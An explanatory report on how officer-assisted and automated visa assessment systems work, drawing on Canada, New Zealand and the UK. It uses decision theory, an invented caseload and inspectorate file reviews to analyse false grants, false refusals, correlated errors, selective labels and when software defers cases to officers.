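# Officer-assisted and fully automated visa assessment: how the designs work, how they err and who answers for them

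## How visa applications are decided and where software takes part

In visa assessment, a government decides whether a foreign national may travel to its territory, for what purpose and for how long. An immigration or consular officer usually makes the decision, and in many countries the officer now works with software. How much the software does varies widely. In an officer-assisted design, it sorts, summarises or flags applications, and an officer decides every one. In a fully automated design, software grants or refuses a visa without any person examining the application. Approve-only automation falls between the two, because software may make favourable findings alone but must pass whatever it cannot approve to an officer.

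Canada approved 816,745 visitor visas in the first eight months of 2026, as Singh reported in *Canada Visitor Visa Approvals Jump In 2026, But Not For Everyone* (2026). Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department responsible, refused 51% of visitor visa applications in the first nine months of 2025, according to its briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM* (2025). Canada is a useful example because IRCC publishes a list of its tools and the kind of rules each one uses.

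### One application, from form to reasons

Suppose a shopkeeper in Nairobi wants to spend three weeks with her brother in Calgary. She fills in a form and attaches bank statements and a letter from him. Software may already take part at this stage. ITWeb's *AI tools speed up visa admin as demand rises* (2026) reports that VFS Global, a contractor that handles visa paperwork for governments, uses AI to copy details from passports and hotel bookings into application forms and to compare documents with the list of requirements. Staff also carry out checks. Inside IRCC, simple scripts copy data from one system to another, which clerks used to do by hand. Someone then checks that the application is complete, and IRCC's *After you apply* warns that the department may refuse an incomplete one. Mistakes at this stage can also cause problems later. A law-firm article on Mondaq about American visas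 warns that a date that differs between two forms may raise questions.

The next step, checking identity, is the part of the process closest to a plain question of fact. The shopkeeper gives her fingerprints and a photo, and the federal police compare the prints with records of criminals, refugee claimants, deportees and earlier temporary applicants, according to IRCC's *What we do after we give us your fingerprints and photo*. The department may also send the prints to Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The results return to its main case system, and officials take her prints again when she lands to make sure that the traveller is the applicant, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024).

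Eligibility means meeting the conditions of the visa, such as having funds and a genuine purpose. For a visitor, the most important condition depends on what the applicant will do in the future. Canadian regulations tell an officer to issue the visa if the evidence establishes that the applicant "will leave Canada by the end of the period authorized for their stay", as quoted in Meurrens Law's *Leaving Canada by the end of Authorized Stay*. IRCC says that the vast majority of refusals happen because an officer was not satisfied that the applicant would leave on time.

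European law requires the same kind of forecast. In the case of Mr Koushkaki, an Iranian whom the German embassy in Tehran had refused a visa, the EU's highest court held that visa authorities must make complex evaluations, which include predicting the applicant's conduct. They consider the applicant's family, income, past travel, ties at home and the situation in the home country. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A 'Schengen visa' may be refused only on the grounds expressly provided* (2013), its summary of the judgment, adds that the authorities need not be certain the applicant would stay on. They must refuse if they have reasonable doubt about the applicant's intention to leave. A bank balance or a house is evidence of how likely someone is to leave, but no document can settle the question, and the reasonable-doubt standard allows the refusal of some people who would have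 gone home.

Admissibility is a separate question of whether the applicant is barred on grounds such as crime, security or health. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* on security screening, IRCC officers check the applicant's details against databases and look for risk indicators. If they find any, they refer the file to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) for fuller screening. Partner countries may also supply adverse information, according to *SECD* (2026), an IRCC briefing for a Senate committee. The department can also ask for a medical exam, a police certificate or an interview.

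An officer then grants or refuses the visa. Since July 2025, most people refused a visitor visa have received the deciding officer's notes with the refusal letter, sometimes with sensitive parts removed. IRCC describes this policy in *Explaining application refusals* (2025). If the visa is granted, the shopkeeper can travel to Canada, where a border officer at the airport decides whether she may enter.

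### A ladder of designs

Software can be used at any of these stages, so it helps to order the designs by how much the software determines before a person looks at the file. Most of the examples below come from IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

1. A display aid rearranges information and decides nothing. Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian officers have used since 2018, gathers details from several screens of the case system into one view. IRCC, in *Processing aids*, credits it with raising the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office.
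2. Triage sorts applications into groups that decide which officer sees them, how soon and with what checks. Canada's study permit tool does this by complexity. A simple file might come from an applicant under 21 who has sent every document and has nothing adverse on record.
3. A flag marks out applications for extra checks. Canada's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud, and the department uses those patterns to pick incoming files for verification. The tool's output does not go directly to the officers who decide, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) on automation.
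4. Approve-only automation of one step comes next. Canada's tool for overseas visitor visas approves the eligibility of routine applications, then sends them to an officer for admissibility and the final decision.
5. Software can also approve a whole application. Under Canada's temporary emergency travel measure for Ukrainians, it approved eligibility, recorded admissibility and made the final decision in some cases.
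6. At the top, software may refuse as well as grant. Immigration New Zealand allows an automated system to accept or refuse a request for a travel authorisation, the light electronic permission for travellers who need no visa, and to grant or refuse an interim visa. For visitor visas it may only grant.

The levels of software involvement overlap in practice. Chinook also lets officers set up risk indicators and word flags and has a generator for refusal notes, according to a court affidavit that Meurrens Law summarised, so a display aid can include parts of a flagging tool. "Triage" can mean sorting applications by complexity, but it can also mean sorting them by a forecast about the applicant. In New Zealand, an immigration manager told RNZ for *'Like swimming in crocodile waters'* that staff fed the overstaying and asylum-claim rates of certain nationalities into the triage system, which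 makes it the second kind. The British tool that rated visa applicants by traffic-light colours until 2020 belongs with New Zealand's system, not with Canada's study permit triage.

A law that allows automated decisions is also weak evidence that a system makes them. A New Zealand official told RNZ (2022) that the new visitor visa software would automate only the approval of certain components and that an officer would look at every application, although the rules already allowed automated decisions. The level of automation can also differ between permissions of the same type. A law firm that works in both countries told the UK Parliament that no human takes part in processing the American travel authorisation, while a person must decide any refusal of the British one. For American visas, the publicly documented tools have lower levels of automation. They flag, route and summarise, and a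 consular officer decides.

### Written rules and learned rules

In Canada, the rules for tools that sort or approve visa applications come from two sources. Officers write some from experience. A simple example would be a rule that sends an application to an officer if it needs more documents. Others come from machine learning. Software analyzes many past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a given type of file, and the department turns the patterns into if-then rules. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review both kinds of rules, and the system cannot adopt new ones by itself. Senior managers approved the machine-learning approach in 2017 to cope with rising visa volumes, and this automation has since assessed more than 7 million applications, according to IRCC's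 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

Reviewers can therefore read a learned rule as easily as a written one. But an officer writing a rule can start from what the law requires, while a rule learned from past decisions predicts whether an officer would have approved the file, not whether the visitor will leave. If officers used to be too hard on some group of applicants, the rule will keep that group out of fast-track processing. In *Automating decision-making in migration policy*, Bither and Ziebarth (2021) worried that Canada's first models could reproduce the biases of past visa decisions. Officers can also write their prejudices into a rule by hand, but then reviewers can at least ask them about it.

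In IRCC's list of tools, learned rules help to approve eligibility only where an officer still has to finish the case. The two systems that approve whole applications, the Ukrainian measure and the travel authorisation, use only rules written by officers.

All of this works very differently from a modern language model reading a file. IRCC does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications. Its tools may come closer to doing so than that rule suggests, since the immigration minister's press secretary listed "generating summaries for officers" among the uses of the department's AI tools, in a statement that appeared in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). Those summaries may only be the short annotations that older tools already produce, such as a note that the applicant is a minor.

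### Errors and who pays for them

A false grant is a visa given to someone who does not meet its conditions or who later breaks them. The public pays for it, mostly by funding the work of finding and removing people. Honest travellers can also face tighter rules as a result. In February 2024 Canada introduced a partial visa requirement for Mexicans after it found abuse of visa-free travel, and the requirement also affected Mexicans who would never have overstayed.

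Many false grants go unnoticed. CBSA (2026) acknowledged that border officials are not automatically notified when a visitor may have overstayed. IRCC needs a lot of manual matching to aggregate exit records. Narcity reported in *IRCC acting on auditor recommendations* that Canada's auditor general, with CBSA's help, traced 39,500 students whose visas were expiring in 2024 and found that only about 16,000 had left. An official told Narcity he was surprised that no tracking system already existed.

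A false refusal turns away someone who meets the visa conditions and would have kept to them. It mostly harms the applicant and the family expecting her, but the host country also loses whatever she would have spent there. The harm can last, because officers may consider an old refusal when she applies again. False refusals are also harder to detect than false grants, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have gone home on time.

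A process error is faulty handling that may leave the outcome unchanged, such as misrouting, avoidable delay or reasons that do not fit the file. Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, described a client whose refusal cited her family ties in Canada. The woman's partner was Canadian, but her children, the rest of her family and her friends were all in the Philippines. Reddy thinks anyone who had examined the evidence would have granted the visa. If so, this was also a false refusal, but the reasons would be defective even if the refusal was correct.

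Delays also harm applicants. Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a University of Toronto study which found that waiting disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. IRCC's own risk assessment rates these harms as moderate at most and reversible. Applicants often have to seek corrections themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* describes an Australian case in which an automated process unlawfully ended the bridging visa of a man identified as Mr D. His lawyer sent the department proof that he had won his appeal, but the department told him to apply again and then refused the new application as invalid.

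### What "a human makes the final decision" can mean

Immigration departments often answer worries about automation by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. That can be true of every design up to and including approve-only automation of one step, but the human's role differs greatly between designs. An officer using a bare display aid has to judge for herself whether the shopkeeper will go home, which is the question behind most refusals. An officer who receives a file from Canada's visitor visa tool finds eligibility already approved. She checks admissibility and can overturn the tool's finding, but she does not have to judge for herself whether the applicant will go home.

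Whether official statements about AI are accurate also depends on what "decision" means. The minister's press secretary said that AI "plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications". IRCC describes tools that make "some decisions", namely approvals of all or part of an application, and some of those tools use rules from machine learning. The two statements are consistent only if "decision" means the last step, or a refusal. The department also assured senators that a trained officer assesses every applicant, which is even harder to reconcile with travel authorisations that software approves from start to finish.

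The assurance is strongest for refusals, since no Canadian tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal. But software still selects which applicants face a full review, and an officer may count it against an applicant that the file was not approved automatically. IRCC trains its officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse. The training is necessary because of automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence for a view already held, such as one suggested by a risk rating. Keeping the fraud tool's output from deciding officers is a sensible guard against both, though an officer who learns that a file went for verification may still guess why.

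Bither and Ziebarth doubted that a person could correct a biased model by making only a perfunctory check. The Koala News, in *home affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*, put the same doubt to Australia's government, which had said that humans make all student visa refusals. The officer might be judging the merits, or might only be deciding to trust a recommendation. Under New Zealand's rules, Immigration New Zealand must treat an automated system's decision as that of an authorised immigration officer for all purposes, even if no officer opened the case.

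## What decision theory predicts about each design's errors

An officer or software can at best estimate the probability p that the Nairobi shopkeeper will breach her visa, most likely by overstaying. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a rule for granting or refusing the visa based on p and a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The refusal threshold

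Let C_FG be the cost of a false grant and C_FR the cost of a false refusal, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Granting turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FG. Refusing turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Refusal is the cheaper choice when p × C_FG is greater than (1 − p) × C_FR. Solving for p gives the threshold:

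refuse when p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FG)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule, in which the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 50% if the costs are equal, 20% if a false grant costs four times as much as a false refusal, and 10% if it costs nine times as much. If a false refusal costs four times as much as a false grant, the threshold is 80%. It can therefore be right to refuse someone who will probably go home. In Elkan's example, a bank can similarly be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

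American figures allow a rough estimate of the threshold using real costs. The full cost of enforcement against one overstayer, ending with removal, is about $18,042, according to the State Department's rule on visa bonds (Federal Register, 2026), the refundable deposits that some visitors must now post. The Center for Global Development's *Refusing Visas, Refusing Income?* (2017) reports that the average visitor to the United States spent $4,400 in 2015. The threshold is therefore 4,400 / (4,400 + 18,042), or about 20%.

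The 20% threshold depends heavily on how costs and gains are counted. The government pays the $18,042 only when it pursues an overstayer. If it pursued one in ten, the average cost would fall to about $1,804 and the threshold would rise to 71%. But a visitor's spending is not all profit. If only a quarter of it counts as a gain to the host country, and the enforcement cost stays at the full $18,042, the threshold is 6%. Neither figure includes the shopkeeper's own loss or her brother's. Two officials could therefore agree on how likely she is to overstay and still disagree about whether to let her in.

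It is also easy to count a cost twice. Elkan warns analysts to measure every cost from the same baseline. Entering the shopkeeper's $4,400 as a gain from granting and again as a loss from refusing would raise the threshold from 20% to 33%.

Visa law sets no numerical threshold for refusal, but how an officer applies a legal standard implies how she weighs the two kinds of error. If an officer in Europe treats a 10% chance of overstaying as reasonable doubt, she is acting as if a false grant were nine times as bad as a false refusal. American law presumes that a visitor intends to immigrate unless the applicant shows otherwise, which also lowers the threshold.

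When the costs of errors differ from case to case, each case has its own threshold, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes. A woman who wants to see her dying father loses more from a false refusal than a tourist who can come next year, so an officer should accept a higher risk in her case. An officer can do this without using a formula, but software with one cut-off can do it only if somebody has written the exception into its rules.

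### An invented caseload of 100,000

The threshold applies to one file at a time, so comparing designs requires a whole caseload. In an invented caseload of 100,000 applicants, 10,000 would breach their visas and 90,000 would not. Officers decide every file. They wrongly refuse 8% of the applicants who would not breach, making 7,200 false refusals, and wrongly grant visas to 40% of those who would, making 4,000 false grants.

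Now the government introduces approve-only automation. Software approves the 50,000 clearest files, and 1,000 of those applicants go on to breach. Officers decide the other 50,000, of whom 41,000 are genuine applicants and 9,000 would breach. If the officers' error rates stay the same, they make 3,280 false refusals and 3,600 false grants. With the software's 1,000, false grants total 4,600.

Automation has removed 3,920 false refusals and added 600 false grants. The software makes no false refusals because it cannot refuse anybody. False grants rise because officers would have caught 600 of the 1,000 breachers whom the software approved. Automation lowers the total cost of errors as long as a false grant costs less than about 6.5 times as much as a false refusal, which is equivalent to a refusal threshold above 13%. With the dollar figures above, a false grant costs 4.1 times as much, so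 approve-only automation lowers the total cost.

But the calculation assumes that officers do as well on the harder half of the files as on the clear half, and they probably don't. Suppose they had wrongly refused only 3% of the genuine applicants in the clear half, or 1,470 people. The other 5,730 false refusals must then have come from the harder half, where the error rate was 14%. Software that takes over the clear half can prevent only the 1,470. The officers' average error rate is still 8%, but most of the benefit of automation is gone, and at the same dollar costs the conclusion reverses.

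The number of false grants needs the same correction. Breachers whose files fall in the clear half presumably look much like genuine visitors, so officers may have caught few of them. If officers caught only 200 of the 1,000, automation adds 200 false grants instead of 600, and it again performs slightly better.

| Invented caseload of 100,000 | False refusals | False grants | Cost at $4,400 and $18,042 each |
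|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every file | 7,200 | 4,000 | $103.8 million |
| Software approves the clear half; officers' error rates are the same on every file | 3,280 | 4,600 | $97.4 million |
| Same, but officers had wrongly refused only 3% of genuine applicants in the clear half | 5,730 | 4,600 | $108.2 million |
| Same, and officers had caught only 200 of the 1,000 breachers there | 5,730 | 4,200 | $101.0 million |

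Which design does better changes from row to row, although the software does the same thing in the last three. The result depends on how well officers had performed on the files that the software takes over, and an agency that knows only their average error rate cannot work that out.

Officers who see only the applications that software could not approve may also grow more suspicious of all of them. If they came to refuse 18% of the genuine applicants in the harder half, they would make 7,380 false refusals, more than when they decided every application. But they could also become more accurate, because they have half as many files and could spend twice as long on each. If that brought their error rates down to 6% and 35%, the totals would be 2,460 false refusals and 4,150 false grants, better than any row of the table. A department that uses the time saved to cut staff gives up this gain.

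### Scattered and correlated errors

Suppose a fully automated system decides all 100,000 files and makes the same number of mistakes as the officers did, 7,200 false refusals and 4,000 false grants. The expected loss is the same, but the two designs can affect the people refused very differently.

If officers' mistakes are independent, a genuine applicant who is wrongly refused can apply again and will probably be approved. With an 8% chance of error each time, only 576 of the 90,000 would be refused twice. Software given the same file again returns the same answer. If it misreads the statements of one Kenyan bank and 7,200 genuine applicants use that bank, all 7,200 are refused both times. Errors that share a cause in this way are called correlated errors.

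Correlation also makes the total less predictable. Scattered errors at a rate of 8% would cause about 7,200 false refusals every year, usually give or take 200 or so. A single rule would cause none in a year when it has no fault and perhaps tens of thousands in a year when it does. But an auditor who finds the problem with the bank statements can fix all 7,200 correlated errors at once, which nobody can do for 7,200 separate lapses of attention. Officers' errors are also partly correlated, because officers share training, instructions and country profiles. How often they err or disagree when they decide alone has to be measured, and the 8% and 40% here are only placeholders.

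Having a second officer check each refusal before it goes out protects genuine applicants, but it also lets in more people who would breach their visa conditions. In the earlier example, the officers refused 7,200 genuine applicants and 6,000 who would have breached. If a colleague judges each refused file afresh, with the same error rates, and can overturn the refusal, she grants visas to 6,624 of the genuine applicants and leaves 576 refused. She also wrongly grants visas to 2,400 of the others, because checking only refusals shifts the system towards granting.

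If the second officer instead follows the first in nine cases out of ten and judges afresh only in the tenth, she corrects 662 false refusals and leaves 6,538 in place. The department has then paid for two readings of every refusal and removed 9% of the false ones. Even the first calculation was optimistic, because two officers who read the same file can both be deceived by the same forged letter.

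The same arithmetic applies to an officer-assisted design in which software recommends an outcome and an officer confirms it. If she accepts nine in ten recommendations without judging the case herself, she will correct fewer than a tenth of the software's false refusals, however good her judgment is. Predicting this design's errors therefore requires knowing how often officers judge cases themselves. Researchers have tried to measure this in experiments on people who decide with algorithmic advice.

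Research on language models suggests that using another AI model as the second reader would help less than one might hope, because different models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasters is worth about as much as consulting 1.2 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.77, and about 2.1 if they correlate at 0.2.

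Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. None of these experiments used visa files or tested the simple rule sets that immigration departments mostly run, but they suggest that a department should test whether two language models fail on the same files before using them to check each other.

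### What refusals hide

All these sums require knowing who would have breached, but a government can observe this only for the people it let in. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome that a model tries to predict. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they studied whether machine learning could improve on judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial. They could observe later crimes only among the defendants whom judges had released, so the data for evaluating the judges depended on the judges' own decisions.

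Visa records have the same gap. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025), visitors overstayed in 1.15% of the 46.7 million admissions by air or sea that were due to end in fiscal year 2024. Among travellers from countries outside the visa waiver programme, excluding Canada and Mexico, 2.22% had no recorded departure. These rates, though far below a 20% threshold, cover only people who had already passed the screening, so they cannot show whether officers refused the right applicants.

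If a country refuses half of its applicants and 2% of those it admits overstay, the share of all applicants who would have overstayed if admitted could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. It is 1% if every refusal was a mistake and 51% if none was.

The label can be wrong even for people who were admitted. The American agency counted 482,954 suspected overstayers still in the country at the end of the fiscal year. By February 2025 the figure had fallen to 427,204, because some had left and others had become permanent residents. A model trained on the first count would have learned from tens of thousands of cases whose status later changed.

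A policy change can widen the gap further. In the first ten months of the American bond pilot, the government recorded fewer than 50 overstays by nationals of the 50 countries covered, compared with 45,488 in fiscal year 2024. Visas issued to these nationals fell by 83%, but that alone would still have left several thousand overstays, so the bonds probably also changed behaviour or screened out people who meant to overstay. The figures can't be used to separate these two effects, or to estimate how many honest visitors could not raise $10,000.

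Testing a model on the people who were admitted does not solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, cites lending research showing that tests on approved applicants misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a predicted probability to a population with a different base rate, here the overall share of people who breach. Suppose a model trained on admitted visitors, 2% of whom breach, gives the shopkeeper a 10% risk. If 10% of all applicants would breach, the corrected figure is 38%, which moves her from well below a 20% threshold to well above it. The formula is valid only if breachers look alike in both groups and genuine visitors do too. The correction is unsafe here because screening is meant to make admitted visitors look different from applicants as a whole.

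Other statistical corrections have similar problems. A standard approach gives extra weight to admitted people who resemble the refused ones, but if officers refuse everyone of a certain kind, there are no similar admitted people to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argued that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Records usually leave something out, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this makes the problem worse. For example, an officer who interviews the shopkeeper may notice that she hesitates over her brother's job, but in the data her file looks the same as that of a woman who answered at once and got her visa.

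Differences between officers offer a partial way around this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that a person whom one decision-maker refuses might have been accepted by another. Suppose each file goes at random to one of two officers. The strict one grants 50% of applications, and 1% of those visitors overstay. The lenient one grants 70%, including every application the strict one would grant, and 2.5% of those visitors overstay. The additional overstays must come from the extra 20% of applicants, so about 6% of that borderline group overstayed. If refusal is justified only when the risk of overstaying exceeds 20%, the strict officer was too strict.

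That method cannot be used for the 30% of applicants whom both officers refuse. It also requires files to be assigned to officers at random, which is not the case when triage sends risky files to one group of officers and simple files to another. A department that wants to evaluate its officers later should keep some files out of triage and assign them at random.

A more direct remedy is to grant visas to a few people who would otherwise be refused and see what they do. If the experiment is limited to borderline cases, it adds almost no loss on average, because granting and refusing have equal expected losses at the threshold. The law may still forbid it, since European authorities must refuse a visa when they have reasonable doubt, even if granting it would provide better data.

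### When a model learns from refusals

Every application has a decision, so a department can avoid missing labels by training a model on officers' decisions, as Canada did for its learned rules. But a model tested against those decisions can score well and still do the real task badly. In the invented caseload, a model that copied every officer's decision would score 100% for agreement with past decisions and still make 11,200 mistakes.

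A real model would not copy every decision the officers made, and that can be a strength. If one officer refused a file because she was tired and ten others approved similar files, a model that learns the usual decision will approve files like these. It tends to drop scattered errors and keep the ones officers share, which it then repeats more consistently than they did.

A feedback loop starts when a risk score counts past refusals as evidence of risk. If officers refuse many applicants from one country, perhaps for poor reasons, the score for that country rises. The next applicants from there face more suspicion and more checks, officers refuse more of them, and the score rises again. This can happen even if nobody from that country overstays. Critics of the British traffic-light tool alleged a loop of this kind.

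Models that learn from conduct can also fall into a loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as a lender choosing between two groups of applicants. One group makes up 10% of applicants and the other 90%, and everyone in both would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for the smaller group, so the lender lends only to them. They all repay, and retraining on the accepted cases strengthens the preference until it reaches the maximum the model allows. The lender never sees that the other 90% would have repaid too. With data on everyone, the same procedure would have ended with no preference.

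The example is deliberately extreme, and its model is too simple to represent both groups as safe. Still, the example does not depend on prejudice, changes in applicants' behaviour or errors in the data. The proposed remedy is to estimate cautiously the range within which the refused applicants' outcomes could lie, and to train against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known. It works less well when the range is wide, as it will be for a group that officers almost never admit.

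Even where tools do not retrain themselves, as in Canada, the loop can run more slowly through policy. The American bond rule treats a country's high visa refusal rate as a sign of overstay risk, on the ground that the two are correlated. A country also needs a refusal rate below 3% to join the visa waiver programme. Refusals by consular officers therefore affect how much suspicion a country's citizens face later.

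Overstay rates can also create a feedback loop. University groups have complained that consular officers use the published rates to refuse students or scrutinise them more closely, according to NFAP's *Analysis of DHS Overstay Report* (2025), a brief from an American research group. But this loop can correct itself, because a country's rate will fall if the students who do get in leave on time. Refusal rates lack this correction because they do not measure how visitors behave after they arrive.

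### When software should pass a case to a person

Decision theory generalises the rule that approve-only automation uses to pass files to an officer. Under the reject option, which dates to Chow's work in 1970, a system hands over a case when its expected loss from error is greater than the penalty for handing it over. Learning to defer also accounts for the person's mistakes. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) sets out, the system should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking.

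The difference between the two rules is large. The American bond rule values a consular officer's time at $135 an hour, so half an hour costs $67.50. With the earlier costs of $4,400 and $18,042, the reject option says software should approve a file itself only if 18,042 × p is less than 67.50, which means a risk p below 0.4%. It should refuse a file itself only if the risk is above 98.5%, so nearly every file would go to an officer.

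At the invented error rates, officers wrongly refuse 8% of genuine applicants and wrongly grant visas to 40% of breachers. These mistakes cost an average of $352 (0.08 × $4,400) for each genuine applicant an officer assesses, about five times as much as the officer's time, and $7,217 for each breacher. With these costs included, software should approve files with a risk below about 3.8%, refuse those above about 35%, and send only the rest to an officer. The clear half of the invented caseload had an average risk of 2%, so the software would probably decide most of those files.

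Taken literally, then, the theory recommends automated refusals, which approve-only automation forbids. But there are good reasons to doubt the upper line. Officers surely grant far fewer than 40% of visas to breachers whose files look very bad, and a lower rate would move that line up. More importantly, nobody has been able to check a score as high as 60%, because a government that refuses such people never learns what they would have done. The estimates are best tested at the low end, where many people got in and where approve-only automation lets software act alone.

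The software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. An applicant unlike anyone in the training data may get a low risk score simply because nothing in her file matches a known warning sign, and a rule that defers only uncertain cases to an officer would approve her. Some checks for unusual files therefore have to be separate from the score.

Deferral also depends on how good the officer is with each type of file, and this can change after the system starts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes the expert's abilities are fixed. Visa officers who no longer see simple files may lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like, or they may become better at difficult ones. A department that set its cut-off from officers' results before automation would need to measure their performance again on the files they now receive.

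## How often officers err or disagree when they decide alone

The invented caseload assumed that officers wrongly refuse 8% of genuine applicants and wrongly grant visas to 40% of those who would breach their visa conditions. Real visa records are not enough to calculate either rate, but they can show how often a second reader finds fault with a decision and, in some systems, how much the outcome depends on which official gets the file.

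### Reading the files again

Britain's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration has staff who can call for visa files and reassess them. For the chief inspector's report *An inspection of Family Visitor visa applications* (Bolt, 2015), they reviewed 499 refusals drawn at random from ten visa offices and judged 33 (7%) unreasonable. UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that decides visas, agreed about 15 of these, or 3% of the sample. It stood by 14 others, in which the inspectors had found no record that the officer considered the evidence in the applicant's favour. In one of those cases, UKVI replied that the officer would have weighed this evidence without mentioning it in the notice.

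Faulty reasoning was much more common than a faulty result. In 150 cases (30%), the decision failed at least one of the inspectors' quality tests. Officers overlooked favourable evidence in 110 cases, misread evidence to the applicant's detriment in 49, and demanded documents that the published guidance did not mention in 41. The inspectors still considered most of these refusals reasonable overall, which makes them process errors. One refusal they did not consider reasonable came from Nairobi, where an Indian woman living in Kenya applied at the same time as her husband, on whom she depended financially. The couple's papers satisfied the officer about his finances but not hers.

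The inspectors picked offices with many applications and high refusal rates, so 7% is not an average for the whole British network. The figures for grants are even less reliable, because in 111 of the 200 cases the officers had kept too few documents and notes for anyone to assess the decision. The inspectors disputed five grants, and UKVI agreed with them about one. UKVI defended some thinly documented grants by saying that the applicant had visited before and gone home. That history helps predict whether someone will leave, but it is poor support for a grant if the file is supposed to prove that the applicant meets every condition.

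Two years later Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, sampled 409 visit and settlement decisions at the two offices. The inspectors disputed 27 of 256 refusals and 3 of 153 grants. UKVI revoked seven of the refusals, agreed to reassess seven more and stood by 14 of the 30 disputed decisions. In 81 cases, a fifth of the sample, the inspectors could not confirm from the retained documents that the decision was reasonable, though it may still have been right.

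In one disputed case, UKVI refused a visa to a delivery driver in Israel whose employer, a large soft drinks company, was paying for a five-day family trip as a bonus. UKVI cited a lack of evidence, although it had contacted the company, which confirmed everything he had said. It later reversed the refusal, but he had already missed the trip. The company would not pay for another, so UKVI refused him a second time.

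Evidence from the border is less direct, because officers there can question the traveller in person. For *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, Tuckett (2026) reviewed 100 randomly selected refusals from the first half of 2025. None was obviously wrong, but the inspectors did not set out to check whether each decision was correct. Even if they would have noticed every mistake, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

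| Refusals reviewed | Sample | Refusals disputed | Poor reasoning or notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family visits, ten offices, 2014 | 499 | 33 (7%) | 211 notices unbalanced (42%) |
| Visits and settlement, Croydon and Istanbul, 2015–17 | 256 | 27 (11%) | 71 notices unsatisfactory (28%) |
| Refusals at the British border, 2025 | 100 | None obviously wrong; correctness not assessed | 25 without a clearly argued decision |

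The visa officers in these samples worked with risk profiles or colour ratings, so they did not strictly decide alone. Officers at Croydon refused under 4% of applications rated green and about half of those rated red. The British figures are therefore a baseline for officers who already have some help, good or bad, from a sorting tool.

### Errors that officers share

Human mistakes are less scattered than the simplest model assumes, because officers who share a misunderstanding can repeat the same error across many cases, much as a faulty software rule would. Officers in Abu Dhabi, Nairobi, Manila and Sheffield were refusing people partly because they had not travelled before, which is not a ground for refusal under British rules. Bolt pointed out that if it were, no first-time traveller could qualify. At another office, officers learned in a session on local culture that students had to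 pass their exams before they could enrol for the next year. They then refused students who had not sent proof of continued enrolment, although the guidance asked only for a letter from the college.

Unreasonable refusals also clustered by office. The inspectors found seven in each of the 50-file samples from Dhaka and Kingston, but none in those from Manila or New Delhi. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide spread across ten samples of this size.

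Managers had reviewed 109 of the 499 family visit refusals, and in 28 of those 109 the inspectors found problems that the manager had missed. Four of the reviewed refusals were unreasonable (3.7%), compared with 29 of the 390 that no manager had reviewed (7.4%). This suggests that review helps, but the numbers are small and managers may not have chosen files at random.

Applying again is the other safeguard, but it corrects scattered errors only if people use it. In the year after Britain abolished the full right of appeal for family visitors, 14% of those refused applied again, compared with the 50% the Home Office had predicted.

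### The same case before a different official

A file review depends on the reviewer's own judgement, as the dispute over the 33 refusals shows. Randomly assigning cases to officials avoids this problem. Officials in the same office should then receive similar mixes of cases over time, so large differences in their grant rates must come mostly from the officials.

The best-known study of this kind, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), concerns asylum, where officials decide whether someone qualifies for protection as a refugee. It covers 133,000 decisions by 884 American asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance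 with another.

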